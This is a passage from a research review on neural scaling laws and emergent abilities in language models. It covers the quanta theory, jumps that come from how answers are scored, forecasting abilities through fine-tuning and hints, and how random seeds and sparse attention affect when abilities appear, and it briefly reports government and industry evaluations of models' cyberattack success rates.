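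The theory also assumes that models quickly learn to use whatever context the training set makes usable, so most of the excess loss comes from context beyond that. Measurements on contexts of up to 12 tokens support this. But the largest training sets in the experiments made only a few tens of tokens usable, while current models handle contexts of over 100,000 tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues also estimated γ from the losses of trained models, so it doesn't come from counts of the text alone.

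This theory does not rule out a role for skills. Each length of context becomes useful only after a certain amount of data, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that models learn tokens later if those tokens depend on longer contexts. Rare skills could be one source of the weak, distant correlations, but the prediction doesn't require knowing how often those skills occur.

### Power laws without unequal frequencies

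In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) asked whether neural scaling laws require a power law in the data. They randomly linked about 8,000 points and generated sequences by walking from point to point, choosing among the links at each point with equal probability. The points occur with similar frequencies, and correlations along the walk fall exponentially with distance rather than as a power law.

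The loss of two-layer transformers trained on these walks still fell as a power law in model size and in the amount of data. Exponential curves fitted worse, with average squared errors about 7 times as large for model size and 24 times for data. Other kinds of curve haven't all been ruled out, but over the range tested, power-law scaling evidently does not require power-law data.

A loss curve can be smooth because learning is gradual. For example, when a program counts how often each step occurs in a random walk, its excess loss falls as 1/D because its estimate of every probability slowly improves. If each step were a quantum that took a fixed number of examples to learn, a learner would acquire all the steps at about the same time, and its loss would drop abruptly.

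Barkeshli and colleagues then trained the same kind of model on data that increasingly resembled language. The simplest text came from a program that chooses each token using only the previous one, and more complex text came from small transformers. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the quanta theory's formula, α/(α+1), to the measured size exponent. It omits the random walks because they don't meet the theory's assumption of unequal frequencies.

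| Training data | Size exponent | Data exponent | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks on a random graph | 1.03 | 0.75 | – |
| Text generated from pairs of tokens | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Educational web text | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | About 0.33 |

The text generated from pairs of tokens had very unequal frequencies, much like real language, but its size exponent, which describes how loss falls with model size, was almost the same as for the random walks. The exponent fell only when the text included dependencies longer than one token, so unequal frequencies alone don't explain how loss falls with model size in these experiments. The quanta theory's prediction was close only for the text generated from pairs, where the exponents varied by about 0.05 between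 model sizes.

Barkeshli and colleagues also confirmed that the exponent of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues found for Pythia describes the total loss. Including an irreducible loss in the fit nearly doubles the exponent.

### Exponents that are the same for all text

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) go further and argue that the exponents hardly depend on the text. They attribute the data exponent to softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. As a model becomes confident in one answer, the training signal weakens and progress slows. They derive an exponent of 1/3 for training time, which also applies to the number of tokens when the model makes a single pass through the data. They derive the same exponent for the number of parameters in well-proportioned models, from separate effects of a network's width and depth.

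These values lie between or near the published fits of the Chinchilla law, and halving the excess loss would take 64 times the compute. Liu and Gore found that formulas with fixed exponents fit the losses of Pythia, Chinchilla and a third family of models well, after they left out some undertrained models. They present the general claim as a hypothesis. *Neural Scaling Universality* traces the effect to softmax in general. However, *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) reports that, in language models, the expected growth in scores appears in some attention components, which select relevant earlier tokens, but not in the output layer.

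The 1/3 exponent is well above the values that Cagnetta and colleagues found for stories and Wikipedia text, but the two theories apply to different conditions. Cagnetta and colleagues limited only the amount of data, while in Liu and Gore's analysis more data also means more training steps. Single-token loss curves offer another possible test. If softmax slowed progress on each prediction separately, a token's loss should decline as a power law, but Wang and colleagues found plateaus before and after the main drop.

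If Liu and Gore are right, skill frequencies change the constants in the scaling law but not its exponents, so nobody could infer them from the exponents. Frequency could still determine when a model learns a particular skill. Huang and colleagues' experiments with invented tasks and Wang and colleagues' changes to the training mixture are evidence that it does, and this evidence doesn't depend on any explanation of the exponent.

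## Jumps produced by the way ability is scored

The stepwise changes in single tokens were changes in loss, but the jumps that made emergence well known were in test scores. These scores depend on how answers are marked as well as on the model.

### Jumps reported in 2022

The best-known case is arithmetic. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports that on three-digit addition a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters scored 1 percent, one with 13 billion scored 8 percent, and the largest, with 175 billion, scored 80 percent.

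Wei and colleagues collected many similar cases. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models answer questions truthfully, only the largest of DeepMind's Gopher models, with 280 billion parameters, did better than chance, scoring more than 20 percent above it. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer averaged no better than chance across the 57 subjects, while the largest versions of GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla did much better.

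Wei and colleagues already suspected that the way answers are scored contributes to the jumps. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers fell with model size, even among models whose scores stayed near chance. But they thought strict scoring was at best part of the explanation, because jumps also appear on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer to be right in every detail, and because strict scoring doesn't explain why the intermediate steps of a solution suddenly improve.

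### How smooth improvement becomes a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) made the suspicion precise. Suppose a model gets each of an answer's L tokens right with probability p. If errors on different tokens are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p^L. The average number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. The table gives both quantities for a five-token answer.

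| Chance that each token is right | Loss per answer token (nats) | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 2.0 | 8% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 59% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 77% |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 5 percentage points to the last column, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95, a step half as large, adds 18. A researcher who marks only whole answers therefore sees almost no improvement at first and then a large one.

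To connect this with scaling, Schaeffer and colleagues suppose that the loss per answer token falls as a power of model size N. Since p is e raised to minus the loss, the score is

accuracy = exp(−L (c/N)^a)

where c and a are positive constants. The negative logarithm of the accuracy should then fall as a plain power of model size, whatever L is.

The three addition scores allow a rough check. Their negative logarithms are 4.61, 2.53 and 0.22. A power law through the first two predicts a score of 72 percent for the largest model, which scored 80. The published scores are whole percentages, so rounding alone could move the prediction anywhere between about 60 and 83 percent. Someone who knew the formula in advance could therefore have forecast the jump fairly well from the two smaller models' low scores.

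The same figures show that the scoring method produced only part of the jump. Between 13 and 175 billion parameters, the loss per answer token must have fallen by a factor of 11, while the size term in the 2022 Chinchilla formula falls by a factor of 2.4. If the loss on addition had fallen only that much, the score would have risen from 8 to 35 percent. The rest of the gain came from the models improving at addition much faster than at predicting text in general, which the formula doesn't explain.

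Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors are not really independent. If per-token accuracy p is 0.9 and answers are five tokens long, the share of fully correct answers can be anything from 50 percent, if no answer contains more than one error, to 90 percent, if every wrong answer has all five tokens wrong. Independent errors would give 59 percent. At p = 0.6 the range is 0 to 60 percent, so token accuracy alone is a poor guide to whole-answer accuracy until it is high.

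Jumps on multiple-choice tests need a separate explanation. A model usually gets a mark if it gives the right option the highest probability. On a two-choice question, raising this probability from 0.30 to 0.49 earns nothing, but raising it further to 0.51 earns the full mark. A test score averages over many questions, so it jumps only if the right option becomes the most probable on many of them at about the same scale. The Brier score changes more smoothly. For two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right answer, so in this example it falls from 0.49 to 0.26 and then to 0.24, with no jump as the probability passes 0.5.

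### Three tests

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they marked each answer as entirely right or wrong, scores on four- and five-digit answers jumped as the models got larger. The same outputs showed steady improvement when they instead counted the tokens they would have to change to correct each answer.

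They also generated more test questions. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right has a 90 percent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 sums, so a short test can make a weak ability look absent. On the longer tests, every model did better than chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as p^L predicts.

The second test surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. At most 5 of its 39 preferred scoring rules showed any sign of a jump. In Wei's hand-compiled list of jumps, over 92 percent occurred under just two rules, exact match of the whole answer and the multiple-choice rule. That percentage would be more informative with the share of all BIG-Bench results that use these two rules, since widely used rules will produce many of the jumps anyway. A more direct comparison changed only the scoring rule. Google's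 LaMDA models jumped on several tasks under the multiple-choice rule, but not under the Brier score.

Finally, the researchers created jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when a sequence counted as correct only if every character in it was right.

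These experiments show that the scoring method can produce a jump, and that it did so in some well-known cases. Schaeffer and colleagues write that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, but that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Predictable jumps can be real

Schaeffer and colleagues define an emergent ability as a sharp and unpredictable change in a model's outputs, and their formula mainly removes the unpredictability. The change is still real, though the word "mirage" suggests that nothing happened. One wrong digit makes a sum wrong, and one wrong line can stop a program from running, so for anyone who needs whole answers, a rise from 8 to 80 percent is a real change in what the model can do. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the outcome that matters may itself be all-or-nothing, in policy as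 well as in practice.

If L counts skills instead of tokens, the formula describes a task that needs several skills at once. The earlier calculations for passages that need eight skills and for GPT-4's six-skill texts on SKILL-MIX used it this way. When the success rate on each skill rises from 80 to 95 percent, success on tasks that need eight skills rises from 17 to 66 percent.

Performance on complex skills can therefore rise late and steeply even if every component improves gradually and the learning has no threshold. This is the simplest available explanation of how smooth scaling produces jumps on complex tasks. It does not require Arora and Goyal's random graph or indivisible quanta, but it does rely on the scaling law for the assumption that the components improve.

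The quanta theory predicts a similar curve for a different reason. If a task needs five quanta, a model with four fails every time, and a model with all five succeeds every time. Partial credit on that task would rise in five steps. Average partial credit over many questions that depend on different quanta would rise smoothly, as it would if every component improved gradually. A smooth partial-credit curve therefore can't be used to tell which account is right.

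### Thresholds under gentler marking

Du and colleagues found some jumps that remain under a continuous score, so the way ability is scored can't explain every jump. They followed three models through training, and all three improved from the start on 8 of the 12 sets of questions. The other four sets were MMLU, C-Eval (Chinese examination questions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, and then improved.

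On MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues replaced the usual marks with the probability a model gave to the right option. This probability also began to rise only at a pre-training loss of about 2.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but they argue that this early improvement doesn't reflect greater knowledge. With four options, a model that always answers A with certainty has a Brier score of 1.5 in their version, while one that gives every option 25 percent scores 0.75, though neither uses any knowledge of the questions. Only a score below 0.75 shows knowledge, and the models achieved this only after passing the loss threshold.

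Du and colleagues make the same objection to the LaMDA result. They suspect that the published Brier scores are averages over the answer options. If so, guessing would score 0.25 on two of the four tasks, 0.19 on the third and 0.16 on the last, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than that. The smooth curves would then show small models learning to spread probability more evenly over the options, and the largest model learning something about the task.

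Snell and colleagues also found a threshold when they scored MMLU and CommonsenseQA using probabilities. Berti and colleagues cite work in which training runs with different seeds split into two clusters, failures and successes, even under a continuous score. In Gu and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies, the loss itself also showed a threshold.

Not all of these results establish a jump. Du and colleagues' scores climb gradually after the threshold, and they tried continuous scores only on the two examination sets. The flat start on GSM8K could still come from the scoring, because a mathematics problem takes many steps and only the final answer counts. The threshold of 2.2 also depends on the training text and on how the model splits words into tokens, so it doesn't carry over to other models.

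A bend is still harder to predict than a curve of the form p^L. Under p^L, even very low scores follow a trend that a large enough test will reveal. Before a true threshold, the score is flat, and a larger test only measures that flat score more precisely. The test format alone doesn't explain the late improvement, because RACE, a set of reading questions with a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the outset. Du and colleagues suggest that the four late sets are harder, which is consistent with a task that needs several skills but doesn't show which skills those are.

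### The dispute over the original plots

Berti and colleagues reject Schaeffer and colleagues' reading of the GPT-3 plots. They object that the partial-credit score can treat a large error as a small one. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 needs only one correction but is wrong by 7,000. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues used a logarithmic axis for accuracy when showing that more test data smooths the curve. On such an axis, a rise from under 10 percent to nearly 100 looks like one more even step. Berti and colleagues add that some of the curves are irregular and that the claimed match with the formula was judged only by eye.

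The complaint about the axis is fair with regard to the size of the change, since the jump still appears on an ordinary axis, as expected from the formula. A logarithmic axis is suited to checking whether small models already show a trend, but not to judging how much more useful the large model is. The complaint about partial credit is weaker, because an answer with three of four digits correct is evidence of some skill at addition, even when the error is large in value.

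The small number of models is a more serious weakness. Schaeffer and colleagues tested only four, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, and most of the gain in accuracy occurs in that 26-fold gap. Their results therefore can't show whether the partial-credit score rose steadily across the gap or jumped somewhere inside it.

In their survey, Berti and colleagues also question how Schaeffer and colleagues identified jumps in the BIG-Bench analysis. The measure divides the difference between a model family's best and worst scores by the typical change from one model to the next. According to Berti and colleagues, only values above 100 counted as jumps. In their example, four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would get 8.5, although most people would call that a jump. They propose lowering the cutoff to 20, which would still exclude this example. With so few models per family,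 the measure is crude at any cutoff.

They cite four tasks on which scores jumped despite partial credit: modular arithmetic, naming chemical elements, translating French into English, and transcribing phonetic symbols. The French result uses BLEU, a score based on how many short phrases a translation shares with a reference translation. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown in simulations that BLEU falls sharply when token errors increase slightly. A score that gives partial credit can still change sharply, so the French example, at least, doesn't settle whether scoring produces the jumps.

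### Seeing an ability coming

Researchers can also test predictability directly, by forecasting an ability from models that don't yet have it. Snell and colleagues do this with fine-tuning. When they trained weak models on examples of a task, the threshold moved to a higher loss, so weaker models passed it. More examples moved it further. They describe performance on the task as

B + A × max(E − loss, 0)

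where B is the score from guessing, A is the rate of improvement past the threshold, and E is the loss at which improvement starts. They then fit E to a formula in the number n of fine-tuning examples,

E = k (log n)^a + C

and extrapolate back to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains. This gives the loss at which a model without fine-tuning should begin to succeed.

They fitted the formula to partly trained 3-billion-parameter versions of OpenLLaMA, an open model. Nearly all of these versions still scored at chance. They checked its predictions on versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and on all four tasks the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one. The models used for the earliest successful forecast took less compute to train than the first model past the threshold, and the table shows how much less.

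| Task | Compute ahead of the threshold |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

A tolerance of 0.1 nats is wide, since lowering Chinchilla's loss by that much would take roughly 30 times its compute, according to the 2022 formula. Many of the actual errors were much smaller, but a forecast that barely falls within the tolerance could still be far off about the compute needed to reach an ability. Meta's Llama 2 models all scored below 0.2 percent on APPS, a set of hard programming problems. Snell and colleagues predicted that a model trained on the same data would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, but this can't be checked because Meta built no such model.

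It is unclear why fine-tuning moves the threshold. Fine-tuning may speed up a change that further pretraining would have brought, or it may bring out an ability the model already has. The same uncertainty applies to the SKILL-MIX experiments, where a few thousand examples taught chatbots to combine skills.

In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) make the test easier instead of changing the model. They show the model the start of a worked solution, show it the whole solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model influence its choice of each token. Scores rise smoothly as the amount of help increases, even for models that score almost nothing without it.

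The p^L formula may explain why hints work. A model that gets each of ten steps right 60 percent of the time solves 0.6 percent of problems without hints, 8 percent when given the first five steps, and 36 percent when given the first eight. Hints therefore make small differences between weak models large enough to measure. Van Adrichem and colleagues likewise found that showing part of a solution makes little difference until most of it is shown.

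The law passes a weighted sum of the hint level and the logarithm of training compute through an S-curve. A given increase in the hint level therefore has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor. Fitting the law to small models at every hint level gives a prediction for a large model with no hints.

The clearest test used Delphi, a series of models with 447 million to 25 billion parameters. Without hints, their scores on GSM8K stayed near zero until training compute reached 10^22 operations. Van Adrichem and colleagues used hints and models trained with at most 10^20 operations to forecast the score of a model trained with 10^23. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual score, 25.9 percent, while an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models missed by 13 points. Across several model families and three sets of problems, hints reduced the median forecast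 error from 21 points to 4.3.

Forecasting over a thousandfold range of compute goes far beyond what Snell and colleagues managed. But the Delphi forecast needed a stronger model that had seen the solutions, so at least one model could already do the task. The main results also cover only benchmarks on which some models in a family scored zero and others did not, so they don't show whether the method could be used to identify an ability that never appears. Even so, the results are strong evidence that scores of zero can hide a trend that is useful for forecasting, and that Wei and colleagues were too quick to infer that an ability is unpredictable from its absence in smaller models.

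### Two results from late 2026

Recent tests of leading models show both patterns. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert and fit an S-shaped curve to a model's successes. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Time horizons doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with much longer tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, doubling at regular intervals, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*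 (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report.

A model's time horizon can double steadily while its success rate on particular tasks jumps. Suppose that a model is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of work. Its chance of finishing a task is then p^L again, with L measured in hours instead of tokens. For an eight-hour task, that chance is 0.4 percent when the model's time horizon is one hour, 6 percent at two hours, 25 percent at four, 50 percent at eight and 71 percent at sixteen. The model goes from almost always failing the task to usually finishing it in four doublings, which take 28 months at one doubling every 7 months.

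The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, observed a much more abrupt change on a single task, which was to compromise Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised the network, while its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), so the change surprised the institute.

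A network attack requires many steps, and the institute's headline result counts only completed attacks. If an attack took 20 independent steps, raising the success rate on each from 80 to 99 percent would raise the chance of completing it from 1 to 82 percent. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with an 82 percent chance. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on many tasks of varying difficulty and found large but partial gains. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group. The jump from no successes to all successes on Zero Energy is therefore partly due to that network's difficulty falling between the two models' abilities.

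Neither result isolates the effect of pretraining scale. METR plots progress against release dates, and developers change many things besides model size between releases. Newsroom America attributes gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers a computer can check. Models remained weaker on tasks that need judgement. When METR had them design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The trend also depends somewhat on which tasks METR includes.

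AISI compared finished products from one company, with their safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. The comparison didn't control for the pretraining text, the later training or the computation each model used during an attack, any of which could have caused the jump. To attribute such a jump to scale, researchers would need a series of models like Delphi, trained by one recipe at many levels of compute, and a test that only the largest models pass.

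## Chance and architecture in when an ability appears

A series of models trained by one recipe usually has only one training run at each size, so a jump in ability from one size to the next may be partly luck. Researchers can check by repeating a run with a different seed, the number that fixes its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Because the training data stay the same, the skill mixture can't explain any difference between such runs.

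### Runs that split into two groups

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on numbers of 40 digits. They used 200 random seeds at each model size. The smallest models all failed the longer sums. At many larger sizes, the runs split into two groups, one with high accuracy and one with low, and the high-accuracy group grew as the models became wider or deeper.

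The table shows how such a split can turn a smooth trend into a jump, assuming that successful runs score 90 percent, failed runs score zero, and the chance of success rises steadily with size.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average over many seeds | One series of models | Another series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% | 90% |
| 3 | 50% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
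| 4 | 70% | 63% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81% | 90% | 90% |

In the first series, the ability appears suddenly at the fourth size. In the other series, it appears at the second size, disappears, and then returns. With one run at each size, 57 percent of series would have a single clean jump, though not always at the same size, and 41 percent would lose the ability at least once after gaining it.

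The addition experiments followed this pattern. The most common result jumped with size, while the average accuracy and the share of runs above 20 percent accuracy mostly rose gradually. The exception was the step from two layers to three, where successful runs appeared abruptly. Zhao and colleagues interpret this step as marking the minimum size at which a network can learn the method at all. Most runs succeed only at larger sizes, so a researcher with one run per size would tend to overestimate the minimum.

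Strict scoring alone could split the runs into two groups, because a small difference in accuracy per digit becomes a large one over 40 digits. The researchers therefore also measured the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, which has no pass/fail threshold, and the runs still fell into groups.

On a counting task, larger networks sometimes did worse. Models trained to count through up to 30 consecutive numbers were tested on 60, with 250 random seeds per size. In four-layer networks, average accuracy fell and then rose as width increased. The successful runs kept improving as width increased, so the average fell because fewer runs succeeded. Single-layer networks were nearly perfect at 30 numbers but failed at 60 at every width.

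Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues imitated it by resetting the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, to random values under 80 seeds. They then trained the whole model further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When these questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most runs scored near zero. At 10 percent, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25 percent, the score from guessing. With more than 20 percent MMLU questions, all the runs did about as well as guessing or better. The split at 10 percent also appeared in the loss on the answers, while the loss on the training text formed a single group.

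The mixture therefore changed the chance of success, and luck determined which runs succeeded. But the runs near zero failed because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format, so the experiment mostly tests whether a model regains a format that the original model already knew. Runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters did not split into successes and failures at 10 percent, but that model was trained for five passes through the data instead of two, so its size may not be the only reason.

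### Learning where to look

One explanation for this luck involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select information from earlier tokens. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A head's attention pattern is sparse if nearly all the weight falls on a few tokens.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. One task was to complete the second copy of a string of numbers. They counted a model as having learned the task at the first checkpoint, or saved version of the model, that gave the correct token the highest probability. This point varied widely between runs of the same size, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. All ten runs learned it at both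 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

The probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. For most of training, checkpoints are 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, apart. The change is therefore abrupt compared with the whole run of 300 billion tokens, but it could have taken hundreds of steps. The same pattern appeared when models had to finish a word seen earlier, continue a numbered list, or name Mary in the sentence about Mary and John.

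To test what caused an ability to appear, Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint before it appeared and replaced the attention weights of individual heads with those from the next checkpoint. Replacing the weights of the 16 most helpful heads together recovered most of the gain. In the copying task, the model needed both a head that had learned to attend to the previous token and another that had learned to attend to the token that should come next.

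This shows that the rest of the network was ready one checkpoint earlier, but not that it had been ready for long. Choosing the heads by their effect on the same prompt also makes a large result more likely.

A network can learn parts of a solution well before its loss falls. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks, such as binary addition and graph search. On six of them, the loss barely improved over a wide range of compute and then fell rapidly. The researchers took the best result from many training settings at each compute budget, so one unlucky run can't explain this pattern. During the flat stretch, simple classifiers could already read some intermediate results, such as the carried digits in addition, from the network's internal activity. Removing the carry from a network that had mastered 16-bit addition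 raised its loss from almost zero to 0.03. Two models with equal loss may therefore differ in how close they are to gaining the same ability.

### Why sparse patterns appear suddenly

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) explains the sudden change with a simplified network. The network receives T tokens, only one of which matters, and must learn both to attend to that token and to use the information in it. At first it attends to all tokens equally, so the important one has a weight of only 1/T, and the network learns very slowly how to use it. Attending more to the token doesn't help until the network has learned something about how to use it. Once both begin to improve, each speeds up the other and the loss drops.

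If each token is a list of d numbers and the important token occurs B times, the flat stretch lasts for a time roughly proportional to

T√d / B

Doubling the number of tokens therefore doubles the learning time, unless the important token also occurs twice as often. In more realistic two-layer transformers, the time grew as d^1.29 × (T/B)^0.80, and the exponents depended on the architecture, the training algorithm and the task. A model can thus learn one of two equally common skills much later because it has to find the important token among a thousand tokens instead of ten, a difference that the skill mixture leaves out.

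Baherwani and colleagues removed differences in frequency with a task they call a sparse linear map. Each example has 16 random bits followed by 16 output bits. Each output bit is the parity of three of the random bits, as in Michaud and colleagues' parity tasks. The three positions differ between output bits but stay fixed throughout a training run.

A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned the output bits in sudden steps. In the step the researchers examined closely, two heads came to focus on the right three positions just as the loss on one output bit fell to zero. Networks with different seeds learned the bits in different orders and at different times. Every example contains all 16 output bits, and each bit depends on three positions, so neither frequency nor the number of positions can explain the order. If a skill required only a fixed number of examples, as in the quanta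 theory, the network would have learned all 16 bits together.

The number of possible patterns probably explains much of the difficulty. There are 560 ways to choose three of 16 positions, 12,870 ways to choose eight of 16, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 of 32. With 32 bits, networks learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on very few or all of the bits.

The researchers also used cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. In the harder versions, the model must work out from earlier rows which of many rules applies. The table shows how changes to the network affected results on the two tasks.

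| Change | Sparse linear map | Cellular automata |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the right attention pattern | Almost immediate learning | Almost immediate learning |
| More heads of the same size | Lower loss | Lower loss |
| 128 tiny heads instead of 8 larger ones | Fast learning | Slower learning |
| More layers | No gain or much worse | Better when there are many rules |
| MLP-Mixer, which mixes positions with fixed learned weights | About ten times faster | Worse |
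| Mamba and RWKV, which carry a running summary of the text | Worse | Worse |

Adding a bonus to the attention scores at the right positions gives a network the attention pattern it would otherwise have to find. When each output depended on eight of 16 positions, networks made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bonus but learned the task in under 1,000 with it. For these networks, finding the pattern was much harder than computing the answer from it. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that more attention heads help because each is a separate attempt to find the pattern.

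Training a model on unrelated data first can also change when an ability appears. The researchers trained models with 160 million parameters on artificial bracket sequences or cellular automata before web text. These models tended to learn to repeat earlier words correctly sooner than models trained only on web text, but they didn't consistently learn to continue numbered lists sooner. This experiment had only four seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that similar initial training on brackets raised average test scores by 1.7 to 1.9 points in each of three seeds. The effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

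### Whether the theories need to predict timing

Changing the random seed or the architecture changes when an ability appears, even if the training text stays the same, so the skill mixture alone doesn't determine the timing. Arora and Goyal could reply that their theory is about averages, so it allows models trained with different seeds to lack different skills.

Chance is a bigger problem for the quanta theory because that theory predicts an order of learning, but its scaling law can still hold when some quanta are randomly delayed. If half the quanta, chosen at random, need twice as many examples as the others, then with α = 0.34 the excess loss is about 10 percent higher at every amount of data than it would be without the delays, and the exponent doesn't change.

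Luck also averages out over many skills. If a model has an independent one-half chance of learning each of 10,000 equally useful skills, the share it learns typically varies by only half a percentage point between seeds. Measured averages are similarly stable. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), the standard deviation of an average test score across three seeds was about 0.4 to 0.6 points for models with 1.34 billion parameters and under 0.1 for those with 3.33 billion. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared fifty Pythia runs and found only two with unusual accuracy for their size. Both had sudden rises in loss during training.

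Architecture may matter little for averages too. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) finds, across over 6,000 model checkpoints, that the relation between training loss and test loss depends mainly on the training data. Transformers and Mamba models followed nearly the same curve when they shared data and tokens. The mixture-of-experts and looped models discussed earlier did differ in ability at equal loss, but mainly on reasoning tasks, and loss on test text may not reveal these differences.

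The reply has limits, because averaging many skills in one model differs from averaging one skill over many random seeds, and the second average can jump. Zhao and colleagues trained models on artificial English to turn statements into questions. The training questions were consistent with two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main auxiliary. Only the second rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a correct question. Other sentences in the training data favoured one rule or the other. When 10 percent of these favoured the correct rule, average accuracy over 80 seeds jumped from near zero to about 80 percent, although some runs still scored zero.

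A smooth average also gives a developer who trains one large model only the probability that the model will gain an ability. Neither theory provides that probability for a particular skill.

### Similar learning times across seeds

Wide variation between seeds seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that the loss on the same token fell at similar times in different runs. They showed only selected tokens, but Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, had studied a million tokens in five runs of a model with 124 million parameters. They counted a token as learned once its loss had fallen halfway from its chance level to its minimum. The training steps at which this happened, measured on a logarithmic scale, had a correlation of 0.84 between runs.

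Architecture seems to make little difference to the probabilities that language models give ordinary words. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained transformer, Mamba and RWKV models on the same text, with six random seeds for each architecture. From step 80 onwards, the models' log-probabilities for words correlated at 0.93 or higher, both between seeds and between architectures. But these runs ended after about 2 billion tokens, which is roughly when copying and related abilities begin to appear in Pythia models, according to van der Wal and colleagues.

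The choice of measure explains part of the conflict. A correlation of 0.84 allows large differences in timing between runs because learning times vary so much from token to token. If about two-thirds of tokens have learning times within a factor of three of the median, the same token's learning times in two runs can typically differ by a factor of nearly two, such as step 10,000 in one run and step 19,000 in the other. Some of that difference would come from error in estimating when the token was learned.

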